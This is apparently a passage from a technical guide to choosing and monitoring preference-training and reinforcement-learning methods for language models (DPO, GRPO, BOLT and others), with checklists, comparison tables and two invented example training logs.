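Du and colleagues planned to train VAR on Anthropic-HH, but its reward models often scored the preferred output lower than the rejected one, which made VAR much less effective. They switched to OffsetBias, a dataset that counters six common biases of reward models, including a tendency to score long answers higher. DPO could have used the original labels without any scores. But a score that contradicts the label isn't necessarily wrong, since annotators often disagree with one another.

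The new reward model was still biased towards length. When asked how to look up the size of a car's fuel tank, the model trained with VAR gave a short, correct answer that scored 31.7. A DPO-trained model rambled about rules on gas storage and scored 60.8. If both answers were in a training set with these scores, exponential weighting at β = 1 would give the DPO model's answer about four trillion times as much weight.

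Automatic checkers make errors too, which matter most on hard prompts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of incorrect ones. If 50% of the model's answers to a prompt are correct, 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 5% are correct, 28% of the accepted answers are wrong. BOLT and SoftmaxGRPO give their largest weights to accepted answers on these hard prompts.

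## Choosing a method and checking a training run

The available feedback rules out some methods immediately, and a short round of sampling rules out others. The six steps below start with the checks that take the least work.

### 1. List the feedback

A developer may have only preference pairs, or may have numerical scores or an automatic check. Scores and checks need an audit before they are used in training. For a reward model, the developer can compare its rankings with human labels on a few hundred held-out pairs. For an automatic check, people can read a sample of accepted answers, mainly from prompts the model rarely solves, because wrong answers make up the largest share of accepted answers there. If the scores rank outputs well but their sizes look arbitrary, converting them to preference pairs is safer.

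Large projects use several kinds of feedback in stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on automatic checks across many tasks, then a separate stage for software engineering, where outputs are slow to generate, and finally training on preference feedback. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts DPO before reinforcement learning and finds that teaching concise answers during DPO can improve the reinforcement learning stage.

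### 2. Check how likely the rejected outputs are

The next check compares the average log-probability per token of the rejected outputs with that of the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the model's answers average −0.6 (a typical token probability of 55%) and the rejected outputs average −2.5 (8%), lowering their probability further risks squeezing.

In widely used datasets, the rejected text may already be improbable under the model being trained, because a different model wrote it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes DPO on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred text and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected text. A large difference in quality is useful, and *Olmo 3* calls high contrast critical for gains from DPO. The difference probably also makes the gradients for the two texts less alike, which reduces displacement.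 If the rejected text is improbable, the developer can sample new pairs from the current model or choose a loss that lowers the rejected text's probability less strongly.

### 3. Sample the reference model

With an automatic check, the developer can draw perhaps 64 outputs for each of several hundred prompts and record each prompt's pass rate. The average pass rate alone is misleading. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of an output with the highest reward. This is the expected number of samples needed to find such an output, so lower is better. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half have 1%, the average pass rate is 25.5%, which suggests that about four samples are enough, but the coverage measure is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

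A prompt with no success in 64 samples may still have a pass rate of almost 5%. Some of the failures are also worth reading, because they may come from a token limit or a checker that can't find the answer, as in Fan's first run. Those problems require a change to the set-up, not the loss.

### 4. Choose the loss

| Situation | Method to try first | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | DPO with a supervised term on the preferred output | Needs no scores or sampling | No finite stopping point for the gap; the term can also raise similar rejected outputs |
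| Pairs only, with improbable rejected outputs | Gate-DPO or NCA | The push weakens as the rejected output becomes unlikely | May suppress harmful behaviour too little |
| Several stored outputs with reliable scores | NCA | Uses the size of rewards and sets a level for each output | Carries over errors in the scores; levels depend on where the outputs came from |
| Automatic check, some successes, little compute | BOLT | One round of sampling, then ordinary fine-tuning | Learns little from failures; accuracy can fall again on a fixed set |
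| Automatic check, compute for repeated sampling | GRPO or a close relative | Acts on the model's current mistakes | Slow, and variety can shrink |
| The same, with rare successes or many updates per batch | LPO or TPO | The update fades as the policy reaches the target | Less evidence from large language models |
| Almost no successes | Demonstrations or easier prompts first | Gives later training something to compare | Someone has to supply them |

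Many published recipes use DPO to train on stored preference pairs and a relative of GRPO when automatic checks supply the reward. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which covers Hebrew models, describes both. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describe GRPO, while *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) uses CISPO. The developers of the Kimi models use target fitting, with a squared loss that fits log-ratios to rewards, much as FlowRL does. Huang and colleagues see little consensus among the leading open models even on which objective to optimise.

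*GroupDPO* (2026) reports results that support including the supervised term from the start. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained with a version of DPO that uses eight outputs per prompt. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks at an earlier checkpoint and at the last one.

| Weight of supervised term | β | Earlier checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 38.2 | 0.0 |
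| 1 | 2 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

The model trained without the term scored zero on all six benchmarks by the end. When the term was included, β had little effect on the best scores, but scores fell less afterwards with larger values of β.

### 5. Set the temperature, anchor and group size

Developers can't copy a value of β from one loss to another. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over all tokens, while the OLMo variant in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) divides each log-ratio by the output's length and uses β = 5.0. For 500-token outputs, that is equivalent to β = 0.01 in the standard loss, a tenth of the common value of 0.1. For an exponential target, the samples from step 3 are a better guide to temperature than a copied value. The developer can calculate their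 weights at several temperatures and reject any temperature that gives one or two outputs nearly all the weight.

Developers can keep the starting model as the anchor, or reference model, replace it periodically with the latest policy, or use no anchor. Huang and colleagues prove that plain policy-gradient training can make the best answer exponentially rare while the average reward rises, even with exact gradients and a starting model that needs only about six samples to find the best answer.

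A small example shows how it begins. Suppose the best answer (reward 1) has probability 5%, a slightly worse one (reward 0.9) has 80%, and a worthless one (reward 0) has 15%. One exact step of size 1 on the logits raises the average reward from 0.77 to 0.79 but lowers the best answer's probability to 4.7%. The common answer gains so much probability that the best one loses some too.

A penalty for leaving the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements is too weak to keep the best answer from losing probability early in training. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the model it is measured from, so each round makes a small, safe improvement. With 0/1 rewards and a single prompt, the problem can't arise under exact gradients, because the average reward is then the probability of a correct answer. The problem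 matters for graded rewards, and the average over many prompts can still hide losses on the hard ones.

Resets don't limit the total distance from the starting model, so a fixed anchor is the more cautious choice with a learned reward model, whose errors training can exploit. When reliable checks supply the reward, many developers use no anchor. Hugging Face's widely used training library sets the KL coefficient to zero by default, according to its *GRPO Trainer* documentation, and both *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs omit the KL penalty. *Dicta-LM 3.0* uses a coefficient of 0.01. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), removing the penalty lowered the average score only from 60.24 to 60.07, though this score doesn't measure the variety of outputs.

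Group size, the number of outputs per prompt, depends on the pass rates from step 3. *NebulaExp-8B* got its best result in these tests with ten outputs per prompt instead of five, but training took 70% longer, so the final run kept five. *Dicta-LM 3.0* uses 32, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 16 in an example configuration that follows DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

*NebulaExp-8B* removed prompts with pass rates of 0 or 1 before training. Ignoring groups with identical rewards during training is riskier when each batch gets several updates. In a small experiment in *Target Policy Optimization*, ignoring these groups raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%. The paper's explanation is that they had been pulling the policy back towards the one that generated the samples.

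### 6. Run a small trial against a well-tuned baseline

A trial of a new method should also include plain DPO or GRPO and supervised fine-tuning on the good outputs, and should try as many settings for each as for the new method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than plain DPO on GSM8K. In a separate comparison at this size, supervised fine-tuning beat DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%.

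Li's result doesn't prove that the variants are equivalent. One of them, ORPO, averaged four points more than DPO, but the difference missed the strict significance threshold used for 19 comparisons. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so a three-point lead in a single pair of runs could easily be chance.

Li also used the same learning rate and β for every method instead of tuning each one. This may have hurt SimPO, which trains the model until the preferred output's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected output's by at least γ/β. With Li's β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, that target is 5, which would make a typical preferred token about 150 times as probable as a rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) searched over settings with targets of only 0.3 to 0.5, and SimPO finished about one point behind DPO, compared with 11.5 points behind in Li's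 experiment.

With the same settings, SimPO was the best method on Li's 7-billion-parameter model. A trial on a much smaller model can therefore lead to the wrong choice of method, and a trial of the intended model on less data is safer.

Test scores should not be used to choose settings or checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used held-out data to choose both, and *Olmo 3* tuned the learning rate and dataset size on a development set.

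The comparison should also include the starting model. In the DPO run for Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, training converged but the model scored below its supervised starting point. Its developers suspected that the drop came from the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the experts, which they had configured for much higher learning rates. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the answers and preserved reasoning.

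### What to log

| Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs, separately | If both fall, the gap overstates progress |
| Probability of the model's most likely output or tokens | A steep rise while recorded outputs fall suggests squeezing |
| Entropy | A rapid fall suggests lost variety, and a sharp rise can mean garbled text |
| Gradient norm | Spikes suggest instability; a low value can mean success or a lack of signal |
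| Output length, and the share cut off at the limit | Sudden growth often means repetition; cut-off outputs can count as false failures |
| Effective sample size | A value near 1 means that one output dominates |
| Share of groups without reward variation | Read it with the average reward, because all-correct and all-wrong groups both count |
| pass@1 and pass@k | If only pass@k falls, the model is losing alternative solutions |

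Most of these measurements are available without extra work. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* records the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs separately, along with entropy and the gradient norm. According to its documentation, DPO typically widens the gap between the two outputs by lowering the probability of the rejected one. The Twinkle library's *DPOMetric* also records the log-probabilities under the reference model. Developers using Hugging Face's trainer have to add their own logging for the probability of the most likely tokens.

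The reward margin in a training log is worth recalculating from the preferred and rejected rewards. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* defines the margin as the average difference between the two. In its sample log, the preferred reward is 0.053621 and the rejected reward is 0.032152, a difference of 0.021469, but the printed margin is 0.002147, a tenth of that.

The loss can be uninformative in GRPO. A reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* explains that the advantages in a group add up to zero, so with one update per batch the printed loss contains only the KL term. In the run that prompted the thread, the gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the model was still learning. But a small gradient norm doesn't prove that training is going well, since Mouiche and Bahi point out that squeezing can happen without an unusually large one.

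verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image models, lists as a warning sign a share of groups without reward variation that stays above 50%. It adds that a fall in the average spread of rewards is usually an earlier sign. The 50% threshold is only a rough guide for text, since the runs by Ellison and colleagues improved with uniform rewards in 54% of groups.

*TailSFT* (2026) shows why pass@k should be measured alongside pass@1. After a model was fine-tuned on unfiltered code data, its pass@1 on a programming benchmark stayed at about 4.2%, while its pass@16 fell from 32.1% to 24.2%.

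### A DPO log that looks like success

The numbers in this log are invented. Two DPO runs with β = 0.1 start from the same model and end with the same figures for the training pairs. The last row shows grades for new answers to 500 held-out prompts.

| Measurement | Start | End, benign run | End, harmful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output, log-probability | −40 | −52 | −52 |
| Rejected output, log-probability | −42 | −68 | −68 |
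| Gap | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Rewordings of the preferred output | −44 | −41 | −57 |
| Unrelated texts | −90 | −92 | −118 |
| Most likely token at each position, total | −14 | −13 | −6 |
| Entropy per token | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average length of sampled answers, in tokens | 42 | 41 | 95 |
| Sampled answers graded acceptable | 78% | 84% | 52% |

The preferred output has lost 12 units of log-probability, which makes it about 160,000 times less likely. The first four rows still look like success, because the gap has grown from 2 to 16 and the loss has dropped by two thirds. The gradient norm probably wouldn't reveal this drop in probability either, because DPO's coefficient has fallen to 40% of its initial value.

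In the benign run, rewordings of the preferred output have become about 20 times more likely, so at least some of the lost probability has gone to equally good answers. In the harmful run, the rewordings and unrelated texts have also become less likely, while the most likely tokens have become even more likely. Together with lower entropy and longer answers, this suggests squeezing and repetition. Mouiche and Bahi use similar probe texts and never train on them.

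Grading fresh answers gives the most direct evidence, because sampling shows where the probability went. The other measurements can look normal even when displacement is harmful. For example, a model that starts complying with requests it used to refuse, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, may write answers of ordinary length and entropy. A fall in the preferred output's probability can also be intentional. Hugging Face's DPO trainer includes a loss, "apo_down", that lowers the probability of both outputs and is meant for models that already write better answers than the preferred ones in the data.

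After the harmful run, the developer should go back to the last checkpoint with good grades. For the next attempt, the developer could drop the pairs with the highest CHES scores, add a supervised term to the loss, or train on new pairs generated by the model.

### A flat loss in a target-matching run

This log is also invented. Two runs fit a target distribution over groups of eight newly sampled outputs with rewards of 0 or 1, and the loss has stopped changing in both.

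| Measurement | Target reached | Too little coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the target | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient norm | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Groups without reward variation | 96% | 96% |
| Groups with only correct outputs | 94% | 0% |
| Groups with only incorrect outputs | 2% | 96% |
| pass@1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| pass@64 | 98% | 24% |

A group in which every output fails has zero distance to its target at the first update, just like a group after perfect training. The first three rows therefore can't be used to tell the two runs apart, but the average reward, which here equals pass@1, can.

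The pass@64 figure is useful for choosing the next step. In the second run, half the prompts have a pass rate of 1% and the model never solves the rest. For the prompts with a 1% pass rate, 64 samples contain a success 47% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of eight, so groups of 64 would help but require eight times as many samples. The prompts the model never solves need demonstrations, hints or easier versions.

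A developer need not stop a run because many groups fail at the start, but should worry if the share of failed groups stays high. In one experiment in *Target Policy Optimization*, about 90% of groups failed completely at first, and the share fell quickly once the model had learned something from the few mixed groups.

With stored outputs, poor coverage can be even easier to mistake for success. When all sixteen outputs for a prompt fail, BOLT weights them equally, so the effective sample size is 16, the maximum. The loss then falls steadily as the model learns to imitate the failed outputs. Logging the number of correct outputs alongside the effective sample size shows the problem before training begins.
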